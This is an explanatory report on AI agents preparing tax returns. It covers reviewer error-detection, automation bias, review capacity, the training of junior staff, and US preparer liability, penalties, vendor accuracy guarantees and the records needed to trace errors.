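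The number of returns matters as well as the error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* gives an example in which AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the error rate, so the agency approves one and a half times as many harmful applications. An accounting firm that tripled its clients could likewise file more wrong returns even with a more accurate agent.

As errors become rare, full review also becomes harder to justify under the decision rule. In the table, its expected benefit falls from $30 to $3. A firm could then use flagged review and a random sample, and reserve full review for returns where a single error would be expensive.

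Reviewers may be less alert in ordinary work than in experiments, where errors are much more common. Four of the six tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study produced faulty code, and 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong. A tax reviewer who has approved 50 good returns in a row has less reason to expect a problem in the next one.

### What helps reviewers find more errors

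#### Planted errors and feedback

One way to make errors less rare is to plant them in some drafts. There is no direct evidence that this would keep tax reviewers alert, but one result from Dissanayake and colleagues is relevant. Some of their tasks produced a visible failure, which showed participants that the agent could be wrong. Participants resolved a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it was in the very next task, but in only one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

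These groups are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Across the whole study, participants resolved about 39% of hidden defects before they had seen a visible failure in that round and 40% afterwards. If visible failures do make people more alert, the effect may last for only one task, in which case a firm would have to plant errors very often to benefit from it.

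Planted errors are more dependable for measuring the detection rate. If reviewers find 26 of 40 planted errors, their detection rate is 65%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. If they also find 130 real errors during the season, there were probably about 200 in total, and about 70 remain. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Deleting the entry for a second W-2 is more realistic than entering an impossible date of birth, which is too easy to spot. The firm must also keep a list of the planted errors and block filing until someone has removed them.

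Telling reviewers what they missed may help too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had performed before giving them three more tasks. The share of hidden defects resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though participants' confidence hardly changed. Every participant received this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

A general warning takes less work but is probably less useful. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received a warning said they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. These percentages count everyone who reported noticing any errors, so they don't show what share of the errors people found.

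#### Deciding before seeing the draft

Reviewers may also do better if they form a view before they see the AI's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when the AI's explanation came first.

Before opening a draft tax return, the reviewer could read the client's notes and last year's return, then write down the expected filing status, the documents that should be in the file, and any major changes during the year. In the head-of-household example, the reviewer would then have recently read the note that the child lived mostly with the other parent when they saw the box the agent had ticked.

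Redoing every entry this way would remove most of the saving from using an agent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) also warns that compulsory checks can take up scarce time or become a formality, and that people can grow attached to a mistaken first view. It seems sensible to reserve the method for a few questions that could change the whole return, such as filing status.

#### Putting the source beside the entry

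The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an AI-assisted annotation task. They were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI.

Showing an image of the W-2 box beside the entry should make checking easier, but a written explanation from the agent may not. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises research on automation bias, reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation such as "the wage figure is consistent with the employer's records" sounds reassuring but gives the reviewer nothing to check.

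This layout helps only with vouching, so the reviewer still needs the list of unused pages for tracing.

#### Giving some decisions only to people

A person assisted by AI doesn't always make better decisions than the person or the AI alone. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which showing AI predictions to professional radiologists did not improve their performance on average, while giving them extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The researchers conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is best to assign most cases to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person assisted by AI.

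A tax firm could divide each return in a similar way. The agent would enter the wages and rules would check the figures, while a person would decide filing status and home-office use from the client's facts, without seeing an AI suggestion. A conversation with the client is the equivalent of the radiologists' extra information about the patient, and it may improve a review more than another AI prediction.

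### When drafts outnumber reviewers

All these methods need reviewers with enough time. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week for ten weeks can complete 800 half-hour reviews. If an agent lets the firm triple its drafts to 2,400, the same reviewer has ten minutes for each.

Software companies have already reached this point. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

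| | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about as many changes each month as before, but the number they approved without comment about doubled. Reviewers therefore gave roughly the same amount of careful review to a much larger volume of code. If the percentages and the volumes cover the same periods, the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

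Despite this, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one, a sign that something had gone wrong, declined slightly. This suggests that thinner human review need not quickly lead to worse results, and the automated reviews may have helped. But many defects never lead to a reversal, and the data come from one company with generous AI budgets, which may not be typical. A tax firm would also have to wait much longer for a similar signal, because IRS notices arrive late.

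A second dataset suggests the company is not an isolated case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of those with no sign of AI use, and the review rate for AI-written ones typically differed by 8.1 percentage points. Since early 2024, review comments per thousand lines have fallen by about half for both kinds.

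Agents also free time that firms can spend on review. Srinivasan and colleagues mention a senior accountant who cut her tax preparation from 180 hours to 15. She used some of the saved time to call every client and go through the return with them, and the rest for new clients and services. The calls could reveal a forgotten job or a wrong filing status, but new clients mean more returns to review.

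### How new reviewers would learn

Firms have traditionally trained reviewers by having them prepare returns first. If agents take over that work, junior staff may never acquire the judgement to check it. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, reports that Christian Catalini, one of the economists behind the cost model of automation and verification, calls this the "missing junior loop", in which firms automate entry-level work because it is cheap and years later lack experts who can check the machines. Public Accountant's *Why AI loves experienced accountants* (2025) also raises the question of how new accountants will gain experience.

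There is some evidence that reviewing well depends on skill in the underlying work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents showed no such relationship. Only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced, so the percentages are rough. The pattern is consistent with the results for radiologists, though neither study shows that people have to gain the skill by doing the work for clients.

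*Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026) proposes training people to check AI's work through practice on synthetic cases and supervised apprenticeships. Tax preparation suits this approach because firms can use invented returns with answer keys. A trainee could first prepare such returns by hand, then review drafts with planted errors and find out immediately what they missed. Preparing returns for real clients gives much less feedback, since many errors are never found. It may also involve a lot of typing from W-2s, which teaches little about difficult questions such as filing status.

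The practice would have to cover the tax work itself. Thomson Reuters describes judging AI output in auditing as "closer to editing than accounting", and argues that most training programmes familiarise staff with the tools without teaching them this judgement. Wu's apprenticeships are still a proposal. Firms would also have to fund them without the income that entry-level work used to bring in, because clients pay for a junior's work on their returns but not for practice on invented ones. Firms might underinvest in such training if they expect to hire experienced reviewers from competitors, which can't work if every firm does it.

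## Who answers for an error

Some errors will get through every check that a firm can afford. Someone then has to answer for the work (accountability), and someone has to pay for the harm (liability). For example, a CPA who signs a return answers for it, but an insurer or a software vendor may pay instead. Both accountability and liability depend on records, because nobody can explain an entry or decide who should pay for the harm it caused without evidence of where it came from.

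An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe tax or lose a licence. The consequences of its errors fall on the taxpayer, the accounting firm or the company behind the agent.

### One $1,500 error in three arrangements

Suppose a taxpayer received a $12,500 pension payment. The form reporting it is in the file, but the agent leaves it out of the return. The payment would have been taxed at 12%, so the tax is $1,500 too low. The IRS notices the mismatch, and the taxpayer settles the bill one year after the tax was due:

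- **Tax:** $1,500.
- **Interest:** about $109, at 7% a year compounded daily. The IRS sets its rates quarterly, and 7% is the figure that CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax Court Penalizes ‘Pretty Sophisticated’ Taxpayer* gives for underpaid estimated tax.
- **Accuracy-related penalty:** $300, or 20% of the underpaid tax, if the IRS charges it.

The IRS needs a ground for imposing the penalty. One is a substantial understatement of tax. In a case where the IRS relied on that ground, the Tax Court restated the threshold, which is the greater of $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax. A $1,500 error cannot exceed that, so the IRS would need another ground, most likely negligence. The taxpayer could still avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith.

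GOBankingRates' *4 AI-Generated Tax Errors To Keep an Eye Out for* also gives a $300 penalty, but for wrongly deducting a $1,500 expense. It calculates the penalty on the deduction instead of the unpaid tax. At a 12% rate, the deduction would reduce income tax by $180, and the penalty would be $36.

If the taxpayer used a general-purpose agent and filed the return alone, they owe the whole bill. They would have a weak defence against the penalty, because they had the pension form and could have seen that the pension line was blank. Recovering money from the agent's maker may be difficult. The *Terms of Service* of AutoTax AI, a small tax tool, make the user solely responsible for the return and exclude liability for taxes, penalties and interest.

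If an accountant signed the agent's draft, the client still owes the tax and interest, but has a better defence against the penalty. The Tax Court's test in Neonatology Associates (2000) requires that the adviser was a competent professional, that the client supplied the necessary information, and that the client relied on the advice in good faith. A client who handed over the pension form seems to meet the second condition, but the other two depend on the facts. *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties*, from Current Federal Tax Developments, describes the requirements as stringent in its account of Ataya, a 2025 case that the taxpayers lost.

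The client may also have a negligence claim against the firm. Klasing & Associates' *What Do I Do When I Miss a Deadline Outline* (2015) explains that damages can include interest and penalties, but include additional tax only if competent advice would have avoided it. The client would have owed the $1,500 on a correct return, so the claim covers at most the other $409, plus any costs of correcting the return.

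A vendor's guarantee does not change what the taxpayer owes the IRS. It is a promise to reimburse someone for part of the cost.

| | Taxpayer uses an agent alone | Accountant signs the agent's draft | Vendor guarantees accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 tax | Taxpayer | Taxpayer | Taxpayer |
| $109 interest | Taxpayer | Taxpayer, who may recover it from the firm | Taxpayer, unless the guarantee covers it |
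| $300 penalty, if charged | Taxpayer, with a weak defence | Taxpayer, with a better defence and a possible claim against the firm | Taxpayer, unless the guarantee covers it |

### Who counts as the preparer

Taxpayers take responsibility for their return when they sign Form 1040. They declare under penalties of perjury that they have examined the return and that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, it is true, correct and complete. An honest mistake is not perjury, but the declaration makes it hard to argue that checking the return was entirely the agent's job.

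A preparer has separate duties. Under the Treasury regulation in Tax Notes' *Sec. 301.7701-15 Tax return preparer*, a preparer is anyone who is paid to prepare all or a substantial portion of a return, or who employs people to do so, regardless of formal qualifications. The signing preparer is the individual with primary responsibility for the return's overall accuracy, but a return can also have nonsigning preparers. Someone who gives enough advice to make completing the return a clerical matter is a preparer even if they enter no figures, while someone who provides only typing or other mechanical help is not.

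The regulation doesn't mention software, but the IRS addressed it in two rulings forty years ago. In *Rev. Rul. 85-189* (1985), a company sold a program that taxpayers used to prepare their own returns. The company had not updated it for a change in depreciation law, so a customer's deduction was too large. The IRS concluded that the company was a preparer because the program made substantive decisions about tax law, even though the company's staff never saw the return.

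The facts of *Rev. Rul. 85-187* (1985) are closer to those of tax agents in 2026. Accountants filled in worksheets about their clients, and a computer firm turned the worksheets into returns using a program with the same depreciation fault. The IRS treated the accountant and the computer firm as preparers, but the accountant still had to sign the return, give the client a copy and keep the records. The accountants had decided how to categorise income and which deductions to allow. An AI agent that makes those choices does more than the computer firm did, so the case for treating its vendor as a preparer looks at least as strong.

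Both rulings interpret the law as it stood in 1985, but the current regulation keeps the distinction between substantive and mechanical help. In another IRS regulation's example of mechanical help, an employee who types clients' data into tax software is not a preparer, even though the work requires judgement about which fields to use, because the employee makes no decisions about the clients' tax positions. By analogy, an agent does clerical work if it only copies W-2 figures, but not if it decides whether a room qualifies as a home office.

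These rules are harder to apply to the maker of a general-purpose agent. The 1985 test for software sold to taxpayers was whether the company had put substantive tax instructions into the program, but a language model can apply tax rules that no developer wrote into it as instructions. The developer might also argue that users pay for a general assistant and not for tax preparation, and the argument would be even stronger for a free service. But a user who uploads documents and receives a finished return has had far more than mechanical help.

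#### Penalties on preparers

Under section 6694(a) of the tax code, as published by GovInfo, anyone who counts as a preparer can owe a penalty for an understatement of tax that comes from an unreasonable position, if they knew or reasonably should have known of the position. The penalty is the greater of $1,000 or half of the preparer's income from the return. For wilful or reckless conduct, it rises to the greater of $5,000 or 75% of that income, according to the IRS's *Tax preparer penalties*.

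An accountant who earned $400 from the return with the missing pension could therefore owe $1,000. The IRS would argue that the accountant should have noticed the form in the client's file. The accountant could reply that the omission had reasonable cause and that the firm normally catches such errors. The vendor could face the same penalty if it counts as a nonsigning preparer, but the IRS may find it harder to show that the vendor should have known about an omission from one return.

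Section 6695 penalizes preparers for procedural failures, such as not signing a return or not giving the client a copy. The most relevant penalty here is for a lack of diligence when claiming head-of-household status, the Earned Income Tax Credit, the Child Tax Credit or certain other credits. According to the IRS's *News and updates for paid preparers*, this penalty is $650 per failure for returns filed in 2026. A preparer who checked a client's eligibility for neither head-of-household status nor the Child Tax Credit could owe $1,300.

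To meet this duty, a preparer has to ask reasonable questions when the client's information seems wrong or incomplete, and record the questions and answers at the time. If an agent fills in the required checklist and nobody questions the client, the preparer could owe the penalty even if the claim turns out to be correct.

### When "the software did it" is a defence

US courts have usually rejected attempts to blame tax software, at least when the user entered the wrong information. In Bunney (2000), the Tax Court reasoned that software is only as good as the information entered into it. *Reliance on tax software does not let taxpayer off the hook* (Smalley, 2017) reports a similar later decision. In 2022, the Tax Court upheld a penalty against a couple who blamed a mistaken software entry (Kroh, 2022, *Tax Court Upholds IRS Penalty Over Mistaken Software Entry*).

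But some honest mistakes escape the penalty. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) points out that, under IRS regulations, an isolated computational or transcription error can be consistent with reasonable cause. In Olsen (2011), a taxpayer made a mistake entering figures from a Schedule K-1 into tax software, and he avoided the penalty because the Tax Court accepted that it was an isolated error made in good faith. Olsen is a summary opinion, so other courts cannot treat it as precedent.

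Blaming a software fault is a different defence from blaming a typing mistake. In Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest, a business had failed to file required reports of large cash payments and blamed its software. According to Gray Reed, the Tax Court rejected the IRS's claim that a software malfunction can never be reasonable cause. The business still lost, and the Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures* notes that nobody had shown that its employees entered the information correctly.

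This distinction is less clear when an AI agent enters the data. The client with the missing pension made no typing mistake, and the tax engine correctly processed what it received, but the agent had skipped a page. Following Dealers Auto, the client would want to prove that the upload included the form and that the agent did not use it. Even then, the IRS could reply that a careful person would have noticed the missing pension before signing.

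#### Rulings that involve AI

The Tax Court has dealt with AI mainly in legal documents. The Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* describes Clinco, a 2026 case involving legal authorities invented by AI, as a warning that using AI requires rigorous checks. In Khoja, a judge questioned an IRS attorney about apparent AI use in a motion the attorney had signed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers*.

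These cases suggest that judges will expect whoever signs a document to have checked it, but they do not settle who is responsible for an AI-prepared return. According to Gray Reed, it was also an open question in 2025 whether a client who relies on a CPA still has reasonable cause if the CPA relied on AI. The client's case seems good if the CPA reviewed the return but is weaker if the client knew that nobody had.

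Relying directly on a chatbot is riskier than relying on a professional. Wood LLP's *IRS Waives* calls reliance on a professional a classic way to show reasonable cause and, citing the Taxpayer Advocate Service, treats AI advice that no professional has vetted as a separate matter. Official guidance gives better protection. Taylor, in *Ask the Tax Editor, October 2*, says taxpayers who reasonably rely on the IRS's published FAQs can avoid accuracy-related penalties even if an answer is wrong. A taxpayer who read only an agent's paraphrase might not have that protection, because it applies to relying on the IRS's answer.

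### Professional duties when using AI

Treasury Circular 230 requires attorneys, CPAs and enrolled agents who practise before the IRS to exercise due diligence in preparing returns. They can generally rely in good faith on what a client tells them, but must ask questions if the information appears incorrect, inconsistent or incomplete. According to the IRS (2026), unlicensed preparers who choose to join its annual filing season programme also agree to follow the circular's duties and restrictions.

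Under one provision, practitioners who rely on another person's work are presumed to have been diligent if they took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. An AI agent is not a person, so on a literal reading the presumption does not cover reliance on its work. A firm that has tested its agent on sample returns could still use the results as evidence of diligence.

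The standards of other bodies divide responsibility in a similar way. The section on reliance on tools in the tax standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) allows members to use tools, but not as a replacement for professional judgement. Australia's Tax Agent Services Act 2009, which the Tax Practitioners Board enforces, requires registered practitioners to provide competent services, including those others provide on their behalf, and to take reasonable care to establish the client's circumstances. In the UK, taxpayers are responsible for their returns, but under the Finance Act 2007 they can avoid a penalty for an adviser's mistake by satisfying HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) that they took reasonable care themselves.

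These general duties do not depend on the technology. The American and Australian standards focus on the professional's conduct, while the British rule concerns whether the client was careful enough to escape a penalty. An accountant who missed the pension form would have trouble under either the American or the Australian standards, whether an AI agent or a junior employee had prepared the draft.

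### What accuracy guarantees pay for

Magnetic, whose agent prepares returns for accounting firms, offered an accuracy guarantee in the spring 2026 tax season and publicised it in June. According to Accounting Today, the return is free if an error changes the final tax by $10 or more. Negozee's *Magnetic launches AI tax agent with accuracy guarantee* also describes a full refund of the preparation fee. The customer is the accounting firm, which is expected to report the errors it finds, and Magnetic uses these reports to improve its product.

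In the earlier head-of-household example, the $3 tax error and the misread digit, which changed the tax by $6, would fall below the threshold. The wrong filing status changed the tax by $975 and should qualify. It is less clear whether the omission of a W-2 that the client never supplied would qualify, because Magnetic could argue that it made no mistake. Accounting Today's event listing, *Magnetic*, uses the more modest term "material-accuracy guarantee".

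Refunding the fee does little for the taxpayer. If the firm had paid Magnetic $100 for the return with the missing pension, it would get $100 back, but its client would still face up to $409 in interest and penalties, as well as the tax. The guarantee gives Magnetic a reason to avoid errors, but the company risks only its fee, however large the error.

Magnetic reported that only 3% of customers claimed under the guarantee in the spring 2026 season. This is encouraging, but the figure counts customers rather than returns. If 100 firms each submitted 50 returns and three firms claimed for one return each, 3% of customers would have claimed, but for only 0.06% of returns. The error rate could also be much higher than the claim rate, because firms can claim only for errors they notice, and the IRS would have found few of that season's errors by June.

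Magnetic's human reviewers are probably a large part of the reason for the low number of claims. According to Negozee, Magnetic puts its document-reading model's field accuracy at 89%, compared with 92% for services in which people verify the data. At 89% accuracy, four or five fields in a 40-field return would be wrong before anyone reviewed it.

#### Guarantees for taxpayers

Guarantees sold directly to taxpayers usually cover penalties and interest but not the tax. Jackson Hewitt's *Lifetime Accuracy Guarantee* covers returns its offices prepare, up to a total of $20,000. H&R Block also reimburses penalties and interest when its tax professionals make an error. Either guarantee could cover the $409 if the company accepts that its preparer overlooked the pension form.

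Many software guarantees are narrower and cover only calculation errors. TurboTax's guarantee, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, lasts seven years but has this limit. FileYourTaxes' *Accuracy Statement* defines calculation as addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Leaving a pension off a return is not a calculation error, so it seems neither guarantee would pay for it.

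The conditions can also shift the risk of an agent's mistakes back to the customer. In *Our guarantees*, the tax-software site 1040.com excludes errors caused by the customer's failure to review imported data, such as W-2 figures. Reading and importing data is most of what a tax agent does, so a guarantee with this exclusion would not cover many of the agent's likely errors. TaxAct requires claims under one of its guarantees within 60 days of electronic filing or 30 days of a penalty, and caps its total payments to any customer at $100,000.

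| Type of guarantee | Likely payment for the missing pension |
|---|---|
| Refund of the preparation fee | The fee, paid to the accounting firm |
| Penalties and interest from any preparer error | Up to $409 |
| Penalties and interest from calculation errors | Nothing |

*TurboTax messed up my returns and now I owe $2,000* (Elliott, 2026) describes a similar problem that didn't involve an AI agent. A human expert at TurboTax Live missed that New York taxed a customer's Connecticut pension, and the customer received a bill for about $2,000. Guarantees of this kind normally exclude any part of that sum he would have owed on a correct return, because that part is tax. The error may still have harmed him, because he might have saved the money if he had known about the tax earlier.

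### Should the agent's maker pay more?

At present, the signing professional answers for the return, and the vendor's contract largely determines what the vendor pays. The argument for keeping it that way is that the signer is best placed to prevent errors in a particular return, because the signer can question the client, compare this year's return with last year's, refuse to file, and stop using an unreliable agent. The client also has one person to turn to and doesn't have to work out which company's software failed. If vendors covered every loss, firms would have less reason to check the drafts.

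The argument for shifting liability is that some errors are nearly invisible to the signer but easy for the maker to fix. One example is the depreciation fault in *Rev. Rul. 85-187*. No accountant could repair the computer firm's program, but a single update would have corrected every return it affected. Suppose a fault in an agent costs $300 on each of 5,000 returns, spread evenly over 500 firms. The total loss is $1.5 million, but each firm's share is only $3,000. If finding the fault costs $20,000, no single firm has a financial reason to look for it, but the maker does if it has to pay for the losses.

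Critics of the present system can add that a signature is a formality if the signer has no time to review. Since 2004, the IRS has allowed preparers to sign with a rubber stamp, a mechanical device or a computer program (*Alternative Methods of Signing for Income Tax Return Preparers*, 2004). The signature therefore identifies who is responsible but doesn't show that the person opened the file. If a firm triples its drafts and leaves ten minutes to review each one, the reviewer will still have too little time, even if held responsible for missed errors.

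This is a good argument against putting all the liability on the individual reviewer, but not against making the firm pay. The firm decides how many returns to accept and how much time reviewers get. Under the regulations for section 6694, it can also owe a penalty if it lacked reasonable review procedures or disregarded them.

Dividing liability by type of error is probably best. The maker would pay for faults that recur across many returns, such as skipping the last page of long scans. The firm would pay for failing to question the client or for taking an unsupportable legal position. *Rev. Rul. 85-187* already treats both as preparers, but preparer penalties go to the government, so clients and firms would need contracts or negligence claims to recover their losses.

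A vendor would reasonably object that many errors have more than one cause. The agent may have skipped the pension form because the scan was poor, and the reviewer may have ignored a warning about an unused page. A contract could split the cost, but only if the parties can establish what happened.

### Records that show what went wrong

To divide responsibility for the missing pension, a firm would need a record of each stage from upload to filing:

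| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The client's original files, with upload times | Did the client supply the pension form before the agent prepared the return? |
| Versions of the agent and tax engine, and the instructions given to them | Could the same fault have affected other returns? |
| The agent's first draft and every later change, with its author | Did the agent omit the pension, or did someone delete it? |
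| Warnings and how someone resolved them | Did the software flag the unused page? |
| Approvals, with the reviewer's name, the time and the documents opened | Did the reviewer look at the pension form? |

The firm should save the output when the agent produces it, because running the agent again later may give a different result, and the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model by then. The surrounding software should record the agent's actions automatically, since an agent's account of what it did can be wrong. If the agent used an IRS answer to a common question, the firm should keep a dated copy. Taylor explains that the IRS also keeps earlier versions so taxpayers can show what they relied on.

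A vendor may hold some of these records, so the contract should give the firm access to them even after it stops using the product. For three years, preparers must keep either a copy of each return or a list of the taxpayers whose returns they prepared. Three years may be too short for a dispute over a seven-year guarantee, and a list of names would not help anyone reconstruct an error.

Keeping more data also creates a privacy risk, because the records contain pay slips, Social Security numbers and family details. Under section 7216 of the tax code, a preparer who unlawfully discloses a client's return information can face criminal penalties. In 1985, the IRS applied this rule to the computer firm as well as to the accountants it served. Before uploading a client's first document, a tax firm should check what its vendor stores, who can read it and whether the vendor may use it to train models.
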